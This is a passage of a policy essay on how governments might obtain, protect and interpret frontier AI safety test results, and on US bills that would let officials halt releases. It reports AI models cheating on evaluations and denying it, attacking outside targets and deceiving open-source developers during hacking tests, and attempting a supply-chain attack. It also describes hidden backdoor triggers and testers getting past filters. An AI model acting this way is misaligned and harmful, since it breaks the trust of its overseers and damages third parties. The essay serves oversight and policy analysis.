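| **Are its weights secure?** | Results of attempts to break into the company's systems | Not needed | Those of the company's defences, not the model |

The UK AI Security Institute measured Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability by giving it tasks and watching what it did. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts this as black-box access even if the company removes the model's refusals, switches off its filters and shows its full chain of thought. Training the model further on hacking examples might bring out more ability. A tester can do that without seeing the weights by sending the examples to the company's servers, and OpenAI offered customers this kind of service for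 GPT-3.5.

A tester can learn a lot about safeguards by trying to get past them, as CAISI did with Anthropic's. But when a request is blocked, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. If the model would have answered, the filter is the only thing blocking the request. Charnock and colleagues therefore include the filter's responses in grey-box access. An agency must guard this information carefully, but it reveals little about how the company built the model.

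Hidden behaviour is much harder to find from outside. Suppose someone has trained a model to put a security flaw into its code whenever a particular phrase appears. If the phrase turned up in one request in a million, a tester who sent 10,000 requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing the flaw:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but Casper and colleagues also cite research in which black-box tests were unreliable at finding hidden triggers. To find hidden aims, a reviewer probably needs material that a competitor would want.

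To judge whether a model's weights are secure, an inspector has to find out who can reach the servers, how the company checks its staff and whether hired hackers have managed to break in. Neither test scores nor the model itself can provide this information, and the inspector doesn't need the model's architecture to get it. But a list of weak points in the company's defences would be very useful to a thief.

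### What deeper access can reveal

Even partial access to a model's inner workings can reveal part of its design. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see the model's scores for possible next tokens could work out details of its architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had already shown how to do this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

1. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token it knows. The length of that list is called the model's width.
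2. If the width is 2,048, every set of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 columns in the table. An attacker can collect any number of sets, but at most 2,048 of them will be independent. The rest are combinations of those.
3. The attacker collects more sets than the largest plausible width and calculates how many are independent. That number is the width.

Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to find that two small OpenAI models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered all the weights in each model's final layer. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

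A model's width is a real secret, but a rival who knew it would still lack the training method and the data. Casper and colleagues argue that safeguards can reduce the risk from auditors to about the level that companies already accept from their own employees. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because developers regularly recruit from each other.

### What confidentiality law protects

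Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. Courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

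A safety test log would usually meet that standard if the law requiring it promised confidentiality. The Court didn't decide what happens without such a promise. The information must also be commercial, and in *CREW v. Department of Justice* (2023) a federal appeals court held that information isn't commercial just because releasing it could harm a business. A journalist could argue that a finding about biological weapons concerns public safety, not commerce. Since 2016 agencies have also generally had to show that they foresee harm from releasing a record, and courts have disagreed about what this means for Exemption 4. Congress could avoid these arguments by exempting test reports from disclosure in the law that requires them.

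Exemption 4 allows an agency to keep a secret, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to. Federal employees who reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. But another law can authorise disclosure, and the act mostly doesn't cover employees of private contractors. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the act, although it can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release the company's records. Neither law helps much after a hacker has taken a file, and neither restricts how an agency uses the information internally.

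Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, request only the data that are strictly necessary, use adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need them. The article doesn't define "adequate", and a company and the AI Office could easily disagree about what is necessary. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The EU's general law on access to documents lets the Commission release commercial information if there is an overriding public interest.

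California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and the confidential summaries of internal risks from the state's public-records law. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to show the summaries only to staff who need them. The state may forward incident reports to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but California's exemption wouldn't bind a federal agency that received one. Companies keep the unredacted versions of what they publish, so the state never receives many of their secrets.

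### How well agencies have kept secrets

On 19 January 2024 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. Four days later, a hacker broke into CISA's own Chemical Security Assessment Tool through an Ivanti device. Chemical plants had used the tool to send the government lists of the dangerous chemicals they held, assessments of the plants' weaknesses and their security plans. CISA had encrypted the files and found no evidence that the hacker took any, but in June it warned companies that someone might have seen them. The government was still storing the files even though its power to demand them had ended in July 2023, when Congress let the law behind the chemical security programme expire.

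This closely parallels a report on how a company guards its weights. In another breach, in 2016, hackers got into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and took companies' earnings announcements before publication. The commission said that traders made more than $4 million by using at least 157 of the stolen announcements.

Other regulators have held valuable trade secrets for decades. Drug companies give the FDA their formulas and manufacturing methods, and pesticide makers give theirs to the Environmental Protection Agency. Both industries still invest heavily in secrets, which would make little sense if the agencies regularly leaked them to competitors. This record is reassuring but incomplete, because a company may never find out how a rival learned its method.

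Officials can also be tempted to trade on the results. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, made more than $3 million by trading shares using confidential information about drug approvals, and in 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. Knowing the likely decisions was enough for him to profit, even without the drugs' formulas. An official who learned early that a listed company's AI model had failed an important test could do the same, so a reporting law should restrict trading by everyone who sees the results.

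An agency's copy gives thieves a second place to look. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a given year a company has a 10% chance of losing a file to a thief and an agency has a 5% chance, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses it is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

The agency's copy therefore raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points. A file that stays with the company adds no further risk, which is a good reason to keep weights, training code and datasets on the company's servers.

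### What a government might do with the results

An agency can also use a secret itself while keeping it from everyone else. The director of the NSA, which protects American government systems but also spies on foreign ones, decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency, provides no way for the public to request the results, and leaves out the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn what it found, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

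The NSA has long shared a leader with Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. Cyber Command openly plans to use AI in attacks. Its first AI officer, Novotny, told an audience that "if we train a model to go hack an entire country," the military would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand. Axios reported that he thought existing military rules were enough to protect them.

An intelligence agency could learn something new from a test if the model found a real flaw in widely used software. The agency could tell the software's maker, which would protect the people who use it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The NSA reportedly kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's stolen tool for exploiting it, and a month later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disrupt British hospitals.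 Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many computers didn't have it yet.

Supporters of NSA testing can reply that few other agencies know as much about hacking, and that the NSA doesn't need a reporting law to get these models. It was using Mythos Preview in April 2026. Defense One (2026) notes that "access" could mean anything from using a company's ordinary service to running a version on the government's own computers. A test score doesn't help the NSA break into a real network, so the concern is much stronger when the agency gets a model without safeguards weeks before anyone else.

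Some commentators consider that head start an advantage. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the government's tests is to show it what is coming, which could help with both attack and defence. On this view, the NSA's dual role is a reason to involve the agency.

The US government already has a process for agencies to decide together whether to disclose a software flaw. Its published rules allow exceptions, including for flaws covered by agreements with outside partners. The June order promises developers nondisclosure terms, and since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether those terms create such an exception. A reporting law could set a deadline for officials to tell the software's maker about any flaw they find in a test.

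Congress could also have results sent to a civilian office such as CAISI, which could ask NSA experts for help. Representative Gottheimer's bill would instead require developers to give the NSA their models and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Training information would help the agency look for hidden behaviour in the models, but the agency doesn't need it to measure their hacking ability.

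### Ways to reduce the exposure

Officials can test a model on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave. Nuclear inspections are a precedent. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites. But the company may see the test questions and train its next model to pass. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site testing the preferred format but consider it unfeasible for now.

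Remote testing can offer some of the same protection. A company could give testers a mock model to write their tests on, then run the tests on the real model and return the results. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, goes further by hiding the model from the testers and the test questions from the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

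Staff with security clearances are useful for biological and cyber tests, where the answers themselves are dangerous. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes a White House framework with secure environments that only cleared officials can enter. But clearances don't stop hackers, and an official can still take what they learned to a rival company. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing. The same rule would make sense for government testers, though the few people who know how to test these models would become harder to hire.

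A company can also write reports in tiers, with a summary for the public, full results for the agency, and the most dangerous logs available only in a secure reading room. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a similar split for government rules, in which officials publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep their test methods classified. American export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits for encryption and computer hardware. The danger is that the public tier disappears, as CAISI's did, reportedly on government orders (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

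Independent evaluators offer the most privacy, because they can see a company's secrets and tell the government only their conclusions. Illinois already requires independent evaluations. A draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire auditors certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Evaluators who work for several developers could carry know-how from one to another, so their contracts would need strict confidentiality rules.

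A government that receives only conclusions has to trust the evaluator, whom the developer often pays. It also has to know how closely the evaluator looked. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an evaluator spends a few weeks with a model and takes most of the company's statements on trust, for roughly $300,000 to $600,000. That may be enough to find an obvious hacking ability, but not deliberate concealment. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues estimate would cost $1 million or more, evaluators spend months checking the evidence themselves and can notice if a company has reported only its best results.

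An evaluator at either level could write "we found no severe risk", so the evaluator should also report what access they had and for how long. If the government doubts the conclusion, its own experts could inspect the logs at the company's offices without taking copies.

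## How much test results tell a government

Supporters of requiring companies to report test results assume that the results would warn a government of danger. Opponents who fear writing immature tests into law doubt that anyone can learn much from the results yet. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to show that a model can't. Officials who receive a score without an explanation of how the test was done may not be able to conclude either.

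### What ten attempts can show

In UK AI Security Institute tests, one version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the model became twice as good at hacking within a month.

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For the first version, the lower end is the success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in ten only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The exact calculation gives about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. These intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so both versions could have had the same true success rate.

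Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would fall at random among the twenty attempts. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among twenty attempts, and in 62,120 of them one version gets at least six and the other at most three:

62,120 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37

Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much in about 37% of such comparisons. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance, so ten attempts each are too few to tell whether the two versions are equally good. If each had made 40 attempts with the same success rates (12 and 24 successes), the figure would be about 1%.

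For some decisions this uncertainty hardly matters, because an attacker can try again. Even at a success rate of 7%, ten independent attempts would give roughly an even chance of at least one takeover, as long as nobody noticed the failures:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

An official deciding whether to warn hospitals didn't need to know if the true rate was 7% or 65%. Retries also explain why Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on a set of ten long attack scenarios even though the model completed nine of them at least once. The average is better for comparing models, and the count is better for judging what a patient attacker might achieve.

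Failures are weaker evidence of what a model can do than successes. If an event has a chance p of happening in each run, the chance that it never happens in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, so a tester who has never seen the event in n runs can't rule out a rate of about 3/n. If the first version of Mythos Preview had failed ten times at Cooling Tower, the simulated network that only the later version finished, its true success rate could still have been about a quarter.

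The same rule applies to much larger tests. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model. Its monitor never gave Astra the highest severity rating, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. That is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about one in 18,000. At a million such tasks a day (an invented figure), there could be 55 cases. The calculation assumes that the monitor misses nothing and that customers' tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff.

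### Three scores from one test

How a tester counts the results can affect an estimate far more than chance does. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's time horizon.

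| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

There is a case for each rule. A business choosing a programming assistant wants honest work, so it would count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has reason to care whether a model can break into the software that is testing it. Leaving the cheating out is a compromise, but it removed the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. There were few long tasks to begin with, as The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

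Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours (again an invented threshold). OpenAI could truthfully report 11.3 hours and avoid them. A regulator who received only that number would not know that two other ways of counting put the model above the threshold.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government with a legal right to the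 results wouldn't need the company's approval to reach a conclusion, though it might have to keep the evidence secret.

Refusals cause a similar problem in biology tests. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, and the company treats a score of 80% as a sign of danger. Astra scored 63%, but it refused or only partly answered many questions because OpenAI trains it to. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and OpenAI sensibly published both and relied on the higher one. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could publish only the lower score.

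The ranking of two models can depend on which reports an official reads. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports later figures from the institute's advanced suite, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%. An official who compared Mythos Preview's 73% from April with GPT-5.5's later 71.4% would wrongly rank Mythos Preview first.

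### Results that are too low or too high

A test may underestimate what a model can do, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which is kept low to make models easier to compare over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the testers removed the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. An official who saw only the first result might have concluded that the sixth task was too hard for GPT-5.5.

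OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because further training, longer runs or better instructions might reveal greater capabilities. Nobody could tell from a low score alone whether the model lacked an ability or the test failed to reveal it.

Scores can also overstate what a model can do. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known flaws in Google's V8 software, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one it recalled from a later year. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra also did well on that version and found two previously unknown flaws. For a government, those two discoveries are much better evidence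 of danger than the perfect score.

Some tests have become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview completed all six of UK AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so the institute can't use them to find where the model would begin to fail.

Tests of behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises the test.

### What UK AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own tests of Astra's behaviour were encouraging. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone appeared to have left the internet connection on by accident. The connection was fake, and other AI models simulated the responses of real systems.

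Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it wrote malicious code and offered it to an open-source project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, or made useful contributions first to win their trust. When the testers more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. The 95% intervals are about 9% to 15% and 0.05% to 1.4%, so chance can't plausibly explain the drop, though it could have if the testers had done only ten runs of each version.

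The finding is useful to anyone who runs such agents, because clearer instructions made the behaviour about thirty times rarer, though they didn't eliminate it. The finding also shows why OpenAI's and UK AISI's results don't contradict each other. Astra can be better behaved than its predecessor in everyday programming and still attack strangers' software when it is stuck on a hacking problem. A government that received only the company's tests would have learned about the improvement in everyday programming but not about the attacks.

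On 28 September, UK AISI concluded in its own post that Astra carries out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also looked for signs that Astra would sabotage AI safety research and found none, but it tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

Government testers can also run the same test on rival companies' models. A developer can't easily do this itself, because competitors won't normally give it a version of their model without safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. A regulator would struggle to make that comparison from developers' separate reports if each developer used its own tests.

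### What makes a report checkable

An official who wants to check a company's conclusion needs at least six things besides the score.

| What the report should give | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The threat the test stands for | A quiz about biology may have little to do with making a weapon |
| The exact model version | Two versions sold under one name may have different abilities |
| Whether safeguards were on | Refusals can make a capable model look ignorant |
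| The number of runs and the effort allowed in each | Ten short runs can miss what a hundred long ones would find |
| How humans did on the same tasks | A score of 45% could be better or worse than an expert's |
| Full logs | A model may have passed by cheating |

Comparing a model with human experts is difficult. OpenAI has two tests of how well a model can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. In one, based on published procedures, Astra scored 45% after adjustment for refusals, below the 54% that marks a strong expert. In the other, based on unpublished procedures, it scored 63%, well above the experts' 36%. An official could therefore receive an accurate report that Astra is worse or better than experts at this work, depending on which test the report used. The 36% is the 80th percentile of scores from only 12 scientists, so two or three people can largely determine it.

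UK AISI has the same difficulty with its hacking tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows why governments need full logs. Every model that UK AISI examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are probably too low, because the AI monitor that searched the logs may have missed cases. When asked, the models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore has staff review the logs before it publishes a capability score.

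*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and includes a three-page template. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society before proposing it. A developer that follows the standard explains why a test is relevant to a threat, how the testers drew out the model's ability, how humans performed and how the results affected the company's decision. These explanations don't require the company to reveal the model's architecture or publish dangerous test questions.

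Government testers were working in a similar way before that. The US AISI (2024) report on OpenAI's o1, from the office that became CAISI, has separate sections on the set-up that let the model act, the number and cost of attempts, the uncertainty in the results and the review of transcripts.

Companies' published reports have often fallen short. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Its reviewers complained that even these companies' reports usually didn't explain how a test related to the risk, which is harder to fix than a missing number. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the index is more than a year old.

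The biology section of Astra's system card explains the threat, gives the number of questions, compares the model with experts and reports scores with and without refusals. An outsider can follow most of the reasoning up to the thresholds. For its new tests of whether a model could help experts design novel pathogens, OpenAI admits that thresholds are difficult to set and says it relied partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of these thresholds, but nobody knows whether they are set at the right level.

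### Whether agencies can keep up

A government also needs people who can read these reports. At about two evaluations a month, CAISI's whole budget of $10 million a year would come to a little over $400,000 each, about the price of the most basic private audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. By their estimate, the same budget would pay for at most ten more thorough audits a year. The comparison is rough, because CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies and not every evaluation is a full audit. Still, the office seems to have enough money to evaluate many models briefly or a few thoroughly, but not both.

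A safety test may be out of date within a month, because changing an agent's tools or instructions can change what the model can do. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September, added two more models to it on 22 September, and a week later added a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

Outside testers are often short of time. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. UK AISI said limited time had made its analysis of how easily humans could monitor the model less thorough. In its post on cheating, it warned that faster releases could leave outside testers without enough time for the checks needed to produce reliable results.

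Receiving full logs would add to an agency's work. UK AISI's ten attempts with Mythos Preview could have produced a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50,000 hours to read them, about 25 years of full-time work. UK AISI uses AI monitors to find the passages that humans should read, and it has released software called Transect that helps people follow what an agent did. An agency that received the logs without such tools or the staff to use them would learn little.

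Testing also requires secure computers. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, and in October it described changes to its security and the remaining work. If this can happen at an institute with about eight times CAISI's budget, a smaller office has good reason to be careful about running its own tests of the most dangerous models.

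Checking a company's tests is cheaper than repeating them. Officials could closely read a random sample of the logs. The European code already requires random samples of prompts and responses, on a small scale. If officials read 300 logs and found no cheating, they could be fairly confident that it affected no more than about 1% of the runs. They would need the right to choose the logs themselves and enough skill to recognise cheating.

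## Whether a government that sees results should be able to stop a release

Supporters of sharing test results with governments disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a release. Suppose officials read a developer's logs and conclude that its new model is too dangerous to sell. Under a law that only requires reports, they can warn hospitals and ask the company to wait, but the company decides whether to release the model.

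Opponents fear that requiring companies to report test results will lead to requiring them to get approval before release. If a model attacks a hospital, the public will blame any official who saw results showing it could and did nothing. Officials who see such results therefore have a strong reason to press for a delay, whatever the law allows. President Trump's June 2026 order ruled out mandatory preclearance, which reassured some of these opponents, but Congress could still impose it.

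Some supporters of reporting think reports are little use if nobody can act on them. Representative Gottheimer said in June that Anthropic had behaved well over Mythos Preview but that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Office of Rep. Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

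If a government can't stop a release, the usefulness of seeing test results depends on the danger. With a few weeks' warning, defenders can fix some software flaws, but they can do much less about a pathogen. In that case, delaying the release may be the only good option.

A law can also ban the release of models whose developers haven't reported, without letting officials judge the results. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, takes roughly this approach. A developer would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced model, or pay at least $1 million a day. It might have to hand over information including the model's architecture, so the bill would also override much of the secrecy about design.

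### What the proposals would let officials do

The American AI Security Act comes closest to preclearance. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to review each covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. A developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Every covered model would have to wait for its review, even if it turned out to be safe, though Gottheimer told reporters that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" (New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

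The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government stepped in. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026)). The bill relies on private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department (U.S. House of Representatives (2026)). A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The evaluator could see unredacted records and would report to the department and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

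The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day for each violation.

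The bill uses California's thresholds for a catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It defines an imminent risk as "present or impending" but gives no probability, so a secretary and a company could reasonably disagree about whether the same test log shows one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. For instance, a company would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary couldn't suspend the model on that ground alone.

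Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, which sets at least as high a bar for halting a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk above the same thresholds. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

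This is narrower than what Anthropic appeared to propose in June. The Institute for Security and Technology described the June proposal as a testing regime like the aviation regulator's, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed. Anthropic would be subject to the law it has drafted, so lawmakers should ask why the draft gives the government less power.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with emergencies rather than releases. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing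 and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered that breach.

Senators have published less detail. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block some unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposes federal standards and "continuous" testing by government and private testers. An aide said enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties (*Sen. Maria Cantwell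 looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, Roll Call, 2026).

### A compulsory test that cannot block a release

OpenAI's June blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

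The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the blueprint line by line and concluded that "mandatory" in it comes close to meaning "advisory". It accepts that a company shouldn't need a single government censor's consent, and it thinks publicity and legal liability would work for most risks, but says they can't undo a biological attack. It also objects to the deadline, because the busier CAISI is, the more models go out untested. It suggests giving CAISI enough money to keep up or granting it a limited extension when it runs late. The House draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

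The table shows who could stop a model under each proposal, and how far each had got by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American AI Security Act** | The NSA, through its recommendations | Before release | In House committees since November |
| **FRONTIER Act, as introduced** | The commerce secretary | At any stage, for an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees since July; Trahan is rewriting it |
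| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before or after release, for a near-term catastrophic risk | Private draft |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | In a House committee since July |
| **Senate negotiators' draft** | The government, subject to a court challenge | Before release | No published text when Stan reported on it in September |
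| **Cantwell's framework** | Undecided | Undecided | Outline only, published in October |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | Nobody | Never | Company proposal |

### One model under three laws

Imagine a company that finishes a model on day 0 and plans to release it on day 30. The model can break into hospital networks, but the company has added a filter that it thinks will stop customers from using this ability. On day 20, outside testers get past the filter. The company will need until day 50 to build a better filter. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify how long the review lasts, so assume it takes 30 days.

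| Day | OpenAI's blueprint | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | The company gives CAISI the model | The company gives the NSA the model, its test results and information about its training | The company's evaluator already has access |
| **20** | CAISI gets past the filter | The NSA gets past the filter | The evaluator gets past the filter |
| **23** | CAISI recommends waiting | The NSA continues its review | The evaluator tells the commerce secretary that the danger is imminent |
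| **26** | The company disagrees | The NSA continues its review | The secretary suspends the release for up to 45 days |
| **30** | The company publishes the finding and releases the model | The NSA extends its review and recommends a better filter | The suspension continues |
| **50** | The company adds the better filter to a model already on sale | The company adds the better filter and releases the model | The company adds the better filter, the secretary lifts the order, and the company releases the model |

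Under OpenAI's blueprint, customers could use the model for 20 days with a filter that CAISI had already defeated. Attackers would also learn from CAISI's published finding that the filter was weak, though CAISI needn't explain how to get past it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on whether the evaluator considers the danger imminent. If it considered the danger serious but not imminent, it would put the finding in a report, and the company could release the model on day 30. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to order a halt. If the judge took two weeks from day 23, the model would be on sale for a week before a halt on day 37. A judge can act faster in an emergency, but the company could point out that success on a simulated network doesn't prove the model could break into a defended hospital.

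Now suppose the testers are short of staff and don't get past the filter until day 65. The model would go on sale on day 30 under OpenAI's blueprint or the FRONTIER Act, and after day 60 under the American AI Security Act. None of the three keeps a model off the market just because officials are slow. But under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could still suspend the model after its release, which OpenAI's blueprint doesn't allow.

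For a harmless model, the FRONTIER Act is the least burdensome of the three, because the company wouldn't have to submit the model for review before release. Under the American AI Security Act, the company might have to wait a month with no benefit to safety.

### Mistakes in both directions

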